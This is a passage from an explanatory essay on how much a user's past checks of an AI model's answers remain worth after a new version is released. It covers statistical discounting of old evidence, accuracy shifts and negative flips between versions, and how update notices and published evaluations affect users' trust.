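First, n checks on the old version leave its accuracy uncertain. The variance of the estimate, which is its average squared error, is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the accuracy. Second, accuracy on this kind of task may have shifted between versions. Suppose the shifts average zero, are independent of one another and have a standard deviation of t. If t is 0.05, accuracy typically moves by about five percentage points, up or down. After k changes of version, the shifts add a variance of k × t². An estimate from m checks on the current version would have a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two totals equal gives the number of new checks that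 the old ones are worth:

m = p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p)/n + k × t²]

If a model is right 90% of the time, t is 0.05 and the user has 100 old checks, then after one change m is 0.09 / (0.0009 + 0.0025), so the old checks are worth about 26 new ones. After three changes they are worth about 11. More old checks shrink the first term in the brackets towards zero, but after one change m still can't exceed p(1 − p)/t², which is 36. A user who had checked ten thousand answers from the previous version would start on the new one with the equivalent of about 36 checks.

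Small collections of checks lose a smaller share of their value than large ones. The accountant's 30 checks are worth about 16 after one model change and 9 after three. By then, someone who started with 100 is hardly better off, because most of the extra precision from the larger collection was about a model no longer in use.

The accountant can use this result in the Beta-binomial rule. Suppose 90 of 100 summaries from Opus 5 were right. For Opus 5.5, the accountant can then set p₀ to 90% and S to 26. If only six of the first ten summaries from Opus 5.5 are right, the new estimate is (0.9 × 26 + 6) / 36, or about 82%. Counting the old checks in full would give 87%, and ignoring them would give 60%.

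### Published ways of discounting old evidence

Statisticians face the same problem when they add data from earlier clinical trials to a new one. A common solution is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 discards the data and 1 counts them in full (*From priors to performance*, 2026). With right and wrong answers, this means multiplying both counts by that power. At a power of 0.26, the accountant's 90 right and 10 wrong answers become about 23 right and 3 wrong.

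The difficulty is choosing the power. *ANPP* (2024), a paper on combining several earlier trials, notes that Chen and Ibrahim linked it in 2006 to the variance between datasets, which is the role that t² plays here. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the best choice. Let N be the number of old observations, E the number of new ones they are worth, d the number of unknown quantities and D a measure of how much the old and new distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation). Then

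1/E = 1/N + 2D/d

A single accuracy is one unknown quantity, so d is 1. For a small shift s, D is approximately s² / (2p(1 − p)), and Reznik's formula becomes the shelf-life formula for one change of version, with the actual shift s in place of the typical shift t. Reznik derived the formula differently, by minimising a penalty that grows steeply when a confident forecast turns out wrong. Exact calculations support the approximation. For 1,000 old observations with a 45% success rate and new ones with a 50% rate, Reznik found the best weight to be 0.0895, which makes the old data worth about 90 observations, compared with 91 from the shelf-life formula.

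Discounting old data too little can make predictions much worse. When the old rate was 30% and the new one 50%, counting 1,000 old observations in full produced a total penalty of 67.4 over 4,096 predictions, compared with 3.2 at the best weight. Reznik concludes that using a large, misleading body of old data at full weight is far worse than using no old data.

But the weight doesn't have to be exact. By Reznik's formula, doubling the best weight adds only about 0.15 to the total penalty, and halving it adds about 0.10. So a rough estimate of t is good enough, and a user in doubt should lean towards discounting more. Reznik also finds that keeping all the old data at a reduced weight is better than keeping a smaller part at full weight. The accountant should therefore count all 100 old summaries at about a quarter each rather than pick 26 of them.

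Another approach is to give older evidence less weight with each new observation. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed this in *The Beta Reputation System* for rating online traders, whose behaviour may change over time. Each time a new rating arrives, their method multiplies the earlier totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 1, all ratings count equally, and with a factor of 0, only the latest counts.

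Forgetting makes trust respond faster to change. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, give the example of five good results followed by a bad one. Starting from a neutral expectation, the estimated chance that the next result will be good is 75% without forgetting and just under 50% with a forgetting factor of 0.5. But forgetting also prevents users from ever becoming very certain. With a factor of 0.9, the weights of all past observations add up to at most 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10, however long the record. ElSalamouny and colleagues put the limit slightly lower, at about eight observations.

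*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) compared several forgetting factors in a study of language-model agents negotiating with one another, some of them adversaries. The researchers recalculated how far the honest agents would have trusted the others under each factor. The honest agents would have detected the adversaries 86.5% of the time with a factor of 0.5, 91.0% with 0.9, and 89.8% with no forgetting. These modest differences fit Reznik's finding that the exact discount matters little.

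Steady forgetting is the wrong method for someone who knows when the version changed, because it discards good evidence while the model stays the same and may keep too much when the model is replaced. Reznik shows that even after a change, old evidence needs only a single discount, because new checks gradually outweigh it. Steady forgetting makes more sense when the model drifts or may change without notice.

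### How far accuracy shifts between versions

The shelf life depends heavily on t, and little published work estimates it directly. Some of the best recent data come from Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, who tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They put 900 questions to each model 50 times, keeping every setting the same. Accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

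| Kind of question | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | −4.1 |
| Following detailed instructions | +1.9 | −3.9 |

The root mean square of these six changes (the square root of the average of their squares) is 4.0 points, which suggests a t of about 0.04. The next table applies the shelf-life formula to 100 old checks on a model with 90% accuracy.

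| Typical shift, t | Worth after one change | Worth after three changes | Most that any number of old checks is worth after one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 | 75 | 900 |
| 0.02 | 69 | 43 | 225 |
| 0.04 | 36 | 16 | 56 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 11 | 36 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 3 | 9 |

The maximum depends on the square of t, so a shift twice as large makes it four times smaller.

The figure of 0.04 may be too high for many ordinary tasks. Xu and Wu chose tests that were difficult for the models, with accuracy ranging from 46% to 67%. A model that is right 95% of the time on a task can't improve by more than five percentage points, and its accuracy may also be less likely to fall by much.

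However, a user's own work is usually narrower than a benchmark, and accuracy in one subject can shift more than the average across a broad test. In Xu and Wu's results by subject, accuracy in medicine fell by 3.2 points at the first change and rose by 6.2 at the second, while accuracy in science moved by about half a point each time. In the four subjects with more than 40 questions, the root mean square change was about 3.5 points, close to the overall figure. Accuracy in law rose by 24 points and then fell by 6, but the test had only six law questions, too few to show much about legal work in general.

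If shifts were independent, as the formula assumes, two changes with a t of 0.04 would typically move accuracy by 0.04 × √2, or 5.7 points. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the net changes were +3.8, +3.2 and −2.0 points, with a root mean square of 3.1, because some of the gains from the first change disappeared in the second. Three comparisons are too few to show that shifts generally cancel out. Over several changes, experience lasts longer than the formula implies if they do, but loses value faster if a developer keeps improving or neglecting the same kind of task.

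Occasionally a shift is so large that old experience is almost worthless. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a paper on separating real changes in models from noise, recalls that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. With a shift of 33 points, the formula makes any number of old checks worth about one new one. (At this size it is only a rough guide, because it assumes small shifts.)

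Users can hardly estimate t from their own records. If the accountant checks 42 answers on each of two versions, and both versions are right 90% of the time, the two observed accuracies will typically differ by about 6.5 points by chance, which is more than the shift the accountant is trying to measure. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Coteach, an AI tool for teachers, fell from 75% to 50% when researchers repeated a test of classifying mathematics tasks. The test had only 12 tasks, so the tool went from nine right answers to six. That is a reason to test it again, but too little evidence to establish how much worse it had become at such tasks in general.

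### When the new version is supposed to be better

Developers usually present a new version as an improvement, so users might treat their experience with the old version as a safe minimum for the new one's reliability. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) examined this reasoning in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, for systems such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They calculated the worst failure rate consistent with an assessor's beliefs, rather than assuming a typical change between versions.

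In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure rate could still be as high as 11%, mostly because of the 10% chance that it is worse. The assessor's beliefs don't rule out that a worse system fails every time. Ten uses without a failure make such a bad system very unlikely and lower the maximum expected failure rate to about 0.5%. After 1,000 failure-free uses, the maximum is about 0.1%. More tests can't lower it further in this example, because the assessor has no firm grounds for believing that either system is better than that.

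Even when the new system is certain to be better, starting from the old system's record can make you too confident in it. Suppose the new version fixes the most obvious faults but keeps rarer ones. Tests would have exposed the obvious faults quickly, but a system with only the rare ones can pass many tests and still fail later. A clean test record is then weaker evidence of reliability than it would have been for the old system. In another of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the worst-case expected failure rate after 10,000 tests without a failure is 0.0138%. Starting from the old system's distribution of failure rates would give about 0.0083%, which understates the worst case by a factor of 1.7.

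The two approaches suit different decisions. For client letters, where a mistake does little harm, the accountant can use the typical shift and accept being wrong now and then. For tax filings, the worst case matters more, and a few fresh checks before relying on a new version are especially valuable because they can quickly show if that version is disastrously bad.

### When experience keeps pace

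How well experience keeps up with releases depends on how many checks fit into the life of one version. At the recent pace, a new Opus arrives about every eight and a half weeks, which leaves time for 42 checks at five a week. Suppose the accountant always moves to the latest Opus, the model is right about 90% of the time on contract summaries, and t is 0.05. If the accountant discounts the record at every release and then adds the new checks, the record eventually cycles between being worth about 65 checks just before a release and 23 just after. The margin of error on the model's accuracy then swings between about 7 and 12 percentage points, and more years of checking at this rate don't reduce it.

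A programmer who can check ten answers every working day does much better than the accountant, mainly because new checks quickly replace lost experience. The programmer's old results don't last any longer. Just after a release, the programmer's record is worth 33 checks, not far above the accountant's 23, because the limit of 36 applies to everyone. A week later, the programmer has added 50 checks and the accountant five.

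Smaller shifts help even someone who checks slowly. With a t of 0.01, the accountant's record would still be worth about 175 checks just after each release, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so experience from several earlier versions would continue to count. Getting to know "Claude" in general, and not just one version, makes sense when shifts are this small.

Five checks a week are too few to rule out rare errors before the model is replaced. If all 42 checks on one version come out right, the accountant can rule out only error rates above about 7%, with 95% confidence. By that standard, it is safe to stop checking only when a mistake costs less than about 14 times as much as a check. With £20 checks, the limit is about £290. A mistake in a client letter costs less than that, but a mistake in a tax filing costs far more.

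## What holds and what breaks when a new version arrives

Two versions with the same accuracy can fail on different tasks, so a user who has learned where the old version fails may check answers that are now right and fail to check ones that are now wrong. The shelf-life formula doesn't account for this because it treats a version's accuracy as one number that moves up or down between releases.

### Counting what a new version breaks

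Suppose the accountant gives the same 100 contracts to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and checks every summary. The results might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

Accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, but this is the net result of eight gains and six losses. The six losses are negative flips, meaning tasks that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Two measures describe how common they are:

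| Measure | Share of the old version's correct answers that the new version | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility score | also gets right | 84/90 = 93.3% |
| Negative flip rate | gets wrong | 6/90 = 6.7% |

The new version either keeps or loses each of the old version's correct answers, so the negative flip rate is 1 minus the compatibility score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the rate this way, but some researchers divide by all tasks instead, which would give 6% here. The two figures are further apart when the old version was less accurate.

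The same two accuracies can produce different scores. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, the score could be 100%, if the new version keeps all 90 correct answers, or as low as 91%, if all eight of its errors are new. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the score would equal the new version's accuracy, 92%. The accountant's 93.3% is only slightly higher, so knowing which contracts Opus 5 summarised correctly barely helps predict which ones Opus 5.5 will.

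### How a better model can make a worse team

The compatibility score comes from *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which studies people who take advice from an AI system but make the final decision themselves. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. If a tenth of the patients are elderly and all the errors fall on them, the new system is wrong about one elderly patient in five, and the doctor has stopped checking those cases.

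To test whether this happens in practice, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which online workers judged whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned a player 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead have the game compute the right answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted its advice would break even. To make money, players had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as all the blue squares.

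The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for the players who received an update. In one group, the updated Marvin made errors only on boxes it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. In another, it made errors on boxes it used to get right. Compared with players who had no update, the first group did better and the second did worse. The second group did worse despite having a more accurate AI because they had to learn its errors again.

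Before an update, a player who knows the old errors perfectly earns 3.2 cents a round on average. After an update that only removes errors, a player who learns the new pattern earns 3.4 cents. But if all of the new errors fall on boxes the player has learned to accept, and the player doesn't adjust, the average falls to 0.2 cents (65% of rounds earn 4 cents, 15% cost 16 cents and the rest earn nothing).

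The players' results stabilized after the disruption, so the game doesn't show that people should always avoid incompatible updates. A better model can make up for the disruption of relearning if it stays in use long enough. Someone who moves to a new version every two months goes through that relearning six times a year.

Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary retraining preserves correct answers. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000 for each of three tasks: predicting whether a convict will reoffend, a patient will die in hospital or a borrower will fail to repay. They used two kinds of model and averaged the results over 500 runs. The successor always ranked cases by risk better, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. The lowest score was for hospital deaths, where the new classifier got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor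 had got right. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic update, however, and a commercial developer's successor may preserve more of the correct answers.

The researchers also proposed a way to train more compatible successors. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the right answer. They added a penalty for new errors:

total loss = loss + λ × (loss on examples that the old model got right)

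An example that the old model got right therefore counts 1 + λ times as much as one it got wrong, or twice as much when λ is 1. As the researchers raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, but each further improvement then reduced performance more. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this also pushes it to copy the old model's mistakes.

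Only a developer can apply such a penalty. Buyers of commercial models can't ask for a more compatible version, and developers seldom publish how compatible a new version is.

### How many correct answers language models lose

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. They kept the instructions the same across versions and counted a grade as correct only if it exactly matched a human assessor's. The table shows accuracy with their simpler set of instructions, averaged over two collections of queries.

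| Change of version | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Newly wrong, share of all judgements | Negative flip rate | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 58% | 37% | 28.0% | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 59% | 46% | 22.6% | 38% | 62% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23% | 38% | 6.7% | 29% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% | 58% | 5.7% | 11% | 89% |
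| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 48% | 49% | 2.3% | 5% | 95% |

Yu and colleagues' results fit only if the figures in the fourth column are shares of all judgements, although the paper describes them as shares of the older model's correct judgements. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turns 6.7% of judgements from right to wrong, and moving back does the same to 21.8%. If both are shares of all judgements, the difference of 15.1 points must equal the gain in accuracy, and it does. Dividing the fourth column by the older model's accuracy gives the negative flip rate. The correction matters most for Llama, where 6.7% looks small because Llama 3 got so few judgements right. Llama 3.1 got more than a quarter of those wrong.

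In every row, the compatibility score is well above the new version's accuracy, so the old version's successes still help predict the new version's. They help most with the two neighbouring Gemini models. GPT-5 mini failed on almost half of what GPT-4o mini had got right.

These rates are probably higher than most users would see. Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, and a grade of 2 where the human gave 3 counts as an error. Some flips may also be due to chance. If an unchanged model gets every task right 90% of the time, independently at each attempt, then a second run will miss about 10% of the tasks the first run got right. Yu and colleagues limited this effect by using the models' least random setting. When they repeated some tests on Gemini three times, its overall accuracy hardly changed, although individual gains and losses could have cancelled out.

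The estimate of t came from Xu and Wu's overall results for three OpenAI models. Xu and Wu asked each question 50 times to account for chance. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the model's success rate on it fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was too large to be plausibly due to chance. When they randomly shuffled the answers between versions, this method found essentially no changes. The table shows the share of all questions on which the models became reliably worse or better.

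| Kind of question | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 straight to GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | 5.0% worse, 8.2% better | 4.4% worse, 7.6% better | 4.8% worse, 10.8% better |
| Olympiad mathematics | 6.0% worse, 17.0% better | 15.0% worse, 9.0% better | 5.0% worse, 10.0% better |
| Following detailed instructions | 8.3% worse, 11.3% better | 13.3% worse, 6.7% better | 13.3% worse, 10.7% better |

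After every change, the model did reliably worse on some questions, even when its average score rose. These figures don't convert into compatibility scores, because a question counts as worse if accuracy on it falls from 95% to 70%, even though the new version still usually gets it right. The researchers also chose these tests because they left room for change. On several better-known tests, each model got most questions either almost always right or almost always wrong.

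The last column is relevant to deciding how often to switch. Someone who skipped GPT-5.5 would have seen reliable losses on 5.0% of the mathematics questions, compared with 6.0% at the first update and 15.0% at the second for someone who took both. The second update undid some of the first update's changes, so skipping a version can spare a user errors that come and go.

Not all of these losses matter to every user. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy at following instructions was 3.9 points below GPT-5.5's under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below when the scoring ignored small formatting differences. A program that expects an exact format would break, but the accountant reading a letter might not notice anything.

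### Whether users notice a change

If users could tell when a model had changed, they would at least know when to start checking again. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people could tell when a facial recognition model had changed. The researchers asked 252 people to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, and for each one the researchers randomly picked one of two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model seemed to be the same as before.

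The old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one 20, and the new one was much better at ranking correct matches near the top. Yet participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in only 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as they would have by guessing. They spotted 56.98% of real changes, but when the model had stayed the same, they recognised this only 38.38% of the time.

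By Mohanty and colleagues' figures, participants reported a change about 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not. Their reports contained no useful information about whether it had changed. The researchers conclude that people were better at noticing changes than at noticing that nothing had changed, but participants tended to report a change whether or not there was one.

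One likely reason is that most searches used a different photograph. A clear portrait and a faded one can produce very different results from the same model, so participants couldn't easily tell whether a difference came from the photograph or the model. Chatbot users have the same difficulty, since they rarely ask the same question twice. When participants compared searches, their judgments followed how accurate the results had seemed, rather than the speed of the search or the number of results, although the screen showed both.

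On average, people correctly judged the new model to be more accurate. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated its accuracy at 34 and the old model's at 18, without knowing which was which. They also spent about 17 seconds less on each search with the new model. Their work improved modestly. They correctly identified 63% of the true matches in the new model's results, compared with 56% in the old model's, and made about as many false identifications with both. This comparison understates the new model's advantage, because it counts only matches that the model retrieved, and the new model retrieved more of them.

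A second study looked at people who knew about the change. Ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits, could switch between the two models and kept diaries for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19.

The users' explanations of the difference between the old and new models often contradicted one another. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one considered a wider range of features. One decided that the new model could read words written on the photographs. Two thought the old model was slower, though both models took the same time to return results. Researchers call such explanations folk theories. These users formed them even though they knew there was a new model. Folk theories can mislead a user who relies on them to decide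 what to check.

Eight searches in one sitting give people little experience with a model, and ten diarists are a small sample. Someone who has used one chatbot every day for months might be better at noticing a change. But the 2017 and 2021 models differed more visibly than many successive chatbots do, and a feeling that "it has changed" is weak evidence either way.

### What an update notice does to trust

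Telling users about an update means they don't have to notice it themselves, but it can create another problem. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people judge whether an AI had correctly named a shape or an animal. Some were familiar, such as a circle or a cat. Others were obscure animals or shapes the researchers had invented, so participants couldn't tell whether the AI was right. The AI was right 80% of the time for ten rounds, then 20% for ten, then 80% again.

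Trust fell while the AI was performing badly. Before the last ten rounds, some participants saw a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its underlying model had been updated. The update message restored trust most effectively, and people who saw it trusted the AI more than they had after the first ten rounds, although the AI was no more accurate than it had been then. On a seven-point scale, their trust was about 0.7 points higher than that of people who saw the same accuracy but no message.

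Some recovery was reasonable, since a real update is a good reason to give less weight to earlier failures. But it isn't a reason to trust the system more than before the failures, when it was just as accurate. Besides announcing a fact, each message began by acknowledging the loss of trust and ended with a hope of regaining it. The promise had this structure too, yet the update message raised trust by about 0.7 points more than the promise did.

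The experiment also suggests that when people can't judge a new version's work, they rely on how it did on work they could judge. The odds that participants would accept the AI's answer on an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high when it had just named a familiar item correctly as when it had just made a mistake. Trust also carried over between kinds of work in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. That was sensible here because the AI's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar items rose and fell together, but a new language model may get better at one kind of work and worse at another.

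Trust is harder to calibrate when an update makes a system worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites Zhang and colleagues for the claim that users often keep trusting a system after an update has reduced its performance. The paper's own experiment provides more direct evidence. In it, 280 people corrected a game-playing agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each round of corrections, the agent switched to a new strategy. Most participants then watched the old and new strategies side by side and chose between them. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

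One group watched the old and new strategies on the board where they had just corrected the agent. When the new strategy was worse overall, they rejected it only 42.0% of the time. A second group, which watched both on a board chosen to make the strategies' scores differ as much as possible, rejected the worse strategy 72.7% of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so people couldn't judge how informative a comparison was by how helpful it felt.

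Participants may have accepted these updates more readily because the updates responded to their own corrections. Even so, the result casts doubt on a natural way to test a new version, which is to repeat the last task that went wrong. If the new version succeeds, the user has seen one improvement but learned little about what else has changed.

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that when an update changed an AI's explanations, people's stated trust could change, but their tendency to follow its recommendations did not. A user who reports being wary of a new version may therefore still accept its answers as often as before.

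### Is a newer version at least as good?

Many users would reply that this matters little because newer models are better, so trust based on the old version is a safe minimum for the new one.

Newer versions often do better on average, but not always. In Xu and Wu's six comparisons of neighbouring versions, the average rose four times and fell twice. *AutoLab* (2026), a test of 36 long research and engineering tasks, compared four pairs of older and newer models under the same conditions. Three of the newer models did modestly better, but the fourth, Qwen 3.6 Plus, did worse than Qwen 3.5 Plus. It remained strong at developing machine-learning models, but scored at or near zero on puzzles, system optimisation and programming for graphics chips. Even MiMo v2.5 Pro, which gained the most overall, got worse at programming for graphics chips.

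A better average also puts a tighter limit on the error rate in large categories of work than in small ones. If a new version is wrong on a share e of all tasks, its error rate on a category that makes up a share g of them can be as high as e / g. Suppose Opus 5.5 is wrong on 1% of everything the accountant gives it. If half of that work is letters, at most 2% of the letters are wrong. If tax filings are 2% of the work, up to half of them could be wrong without raising the overall error rate above 1%. Errors are unlikely to be that concentrated, but the average can't rule it out.

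Users who have calibrated their trust well feel a new version's losses before its gains, because they rely on the model only where the old version was good and do the rest themselves. Suppose an accountant uses Opus 5 for letters, which it gets right 98% of the time, but does depreciation schedules by hand because it gets only 62% of those right. Suppose Opus 5.5 gets 96% of letters and 86% of schedules right. With equal numbers of each, average accuracy rises from 80% to 91%. But the accountant still does the schedules by hand, so the only immediate effect is twice as many wrong letters. To benefit from the new version, the accountant has to try it on schedules again.

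The reply is strongest when the new version is very accurate. A model that is right 99% of the time can newly fail at most 1% of tasks, no matter which ones its predecessor got right. As models get better at a kind of work, negative flips in that work have to become rarer. For the accountant, 99% accuracy is enough for client letters but not for tax filings, where skipping the check is worthwhile only if fewer than 0.4% are wrong.

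Returning to an older version is also risky once a user relies on the new one. Someone who went from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3 for relevance grading would lose more than half of the newer model's correct judgements. Users may still be tempted to go back because providers often cut the price of older models.

### What carries over

Much of what the accountant learned while using Opus 5 is about the work itself, so it still applies when a new version arrives. The new version changes the chance that an answer is right, but the loss from a bad tax filing stays the same, and comparing a summary with its contract takes roughly the same effort. The accountant also still knows which kinds of work give quick feedback and which errors could go unnoticed for years.

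A checking habit carries over to a new version if it doesn't depend on where the old version failed. In the game with Marvin, a player who had learned to check only blue squares would miss every error that moved elsewhere, but would catch some of them by also checking a few other boxes at random. The accountant who checks a random sample of all summaries can do the same with any version, while one who checks only the indemnity clauses, because Opus 5 used to get those wrong, may miss the new version's errors.

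A user's knowledge of how a model handles particular tasks partly carries over to the next version. In Xu and Wu's tests, the success rate on 77% of knowledge questions stayed practically the same from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and on 80% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. For instruction following, the figures were 56% and 57%. On most of the remaining questions, the success rate reliably rose or fell, or the result was uncertain. A user can't easily tell in advance which tasks will change, since Sheng and Lu found no single signal that reliably predicts which individual results will flip.

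Experience with a model family is most useful when successive versions are similar. Google released Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash within three and a half months in 2026, and Yu and colleagues found that the flips became rarer as the series went on. But version numbers are a poor guide to how similar two models are. Llama 3.1 sounds like a minor revision of Llama 3 but had a negative flip rate of 29%, and GPT-5.6 Sol was reliably worse than GPT-5.5 on 15% of the mathematics questions.

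New errors may follow a pattern that users can learn. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash examine cases that an older Gemini Flash model had judged correctly and a newer one got wrong, and they checked 50 of its explanations by hand. With the simpler instructions, it attributed 31% of these errors to the newer model giving too much weight to one detail of a passage, and 14% to applying the criteria too strictly. A user who noticed that a new version was stricter than the last could watch for errors of that kind.

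The best way to phrase a request can change when a new model arrives, so someone who keeps the instructions that worked better on the old model may end up with the worse ones. Yu and colleagues also tested a longer set of instructions, in which the model scored each passage against a list of questions before the scores became a grade. On the 2019 queries, GPT-4o mini was right 56% of the time with the simpler instructions and 39% with the longer ones. GPT-5 mini was right 36% of the time with the simpler instructions and 45% with the longer ones.

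## Relying on published evaluations of each version

When Anthropic releases a new Opus, the accountant hasn't checked any of its answers yet, but other people have already tested it. Their results justify trusting the model only if they would have been worse had the model been unreliable at the accountant's work. So the test has to resemble that work, the tester has to be competent and independent of the developer, and the version tested has to be the one the accountant will use.

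Suppose a developer announces that a new model answers 96% of a set of tax questions correctly. If the questions are about American law, the model could still be hopeless at the work of an accountant who files British returns. The score would be just as uninformative if the answer key were full of mistakes, if the developer had tried several sets of questions and published the best result, or if the developer had used a much higher effort setting than the accountant's software does.

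### What developers and outside testers report

Developers describe their safety tests of a new model in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages. Less than two pages cover hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements, while about 28 cover how well people can monitor the model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The card also includes tests by two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. An accountant can learn from the card whether the model tends to ignore restrictions, but very little about how well it handles depreciation schedules.

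Scores for ability are mostly in the release announcement. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has 40 rows of scores. Thirteen rows have no figure for any Anthropic or Google model, and at least nine come from OpenAI's internal tests. GPT-6 Astra did better than the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all 38 rows that include both. Xu and Wu found that the new version did reliably worse on some questions in every version change they tested, so OpenAI's choice of tests and the averaging within each row probably explain part of this result. The one decline OpenAI reports, that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, is in the text rather than the tables.

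Independent testers try to put every model through the same test. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted a test of office work, such as human resources and customer service, to run in its own harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 51%. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare a model's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best score when the index began was 2.5%, but the newer models also had better supporting software, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

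The research firm SemiAnalysis released another benchmark, GDPx, on 2 November. It covers eleven fields, including finance and law, and Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored just 12%. By contrast, leading models correctly answer almost all of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test from Google researchers that people find easy.

Because these scores are so far apart, the accountant can't simply use a benchmark result as p, the chance of a right answer, when calculating when to skip a check. A benchmark result is more useful for comparing models on the same test.

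Some benchmarks are also badly made. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight benchmarks in October. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

### How soon the results arrive

The table shows how long several evaluations took to appear in autumn 2026. *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a French comparison by Le Recul, gives both models' September release dates. GPT-6.2 Astra's release date comes from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The date for Fable 5.2 is approximate. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reviewed it on 9 November after early access, and Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reported its public release the next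 day.

| Version | Released | Evaluation | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Epoch AI's work tasks | 23 October | 52 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | OpenAI's system card | 3 September | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Epoch AI's work tasks | 23 October | 50 days |
| Fable 5.2 | By 10 November | Epoch AI's work tasks | 17 November | About a week |
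| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | OpenAI's system card | 17 November | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Epoch AI's work tasks | 17 November | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Humanity's First Exam | 24 November | 7 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | GDPx | 26 November | 9 days |

Epoch published its October results late in the life of the models it tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and two-thirds of that time had passed before Epoch published GPT-6 Astra's results. By November, Epoch had its tasks and grading rules ready and could publish on release day. It presumably had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, which only OpenAI could give.

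A tester who depends on a developer for early access is less independent than one who waits for the public release. Users lose little by waiting for test results. Someone who put off switching to GPT-6.2 Astra for ten days could have read every result in the table before switching.

### Which model the score describes

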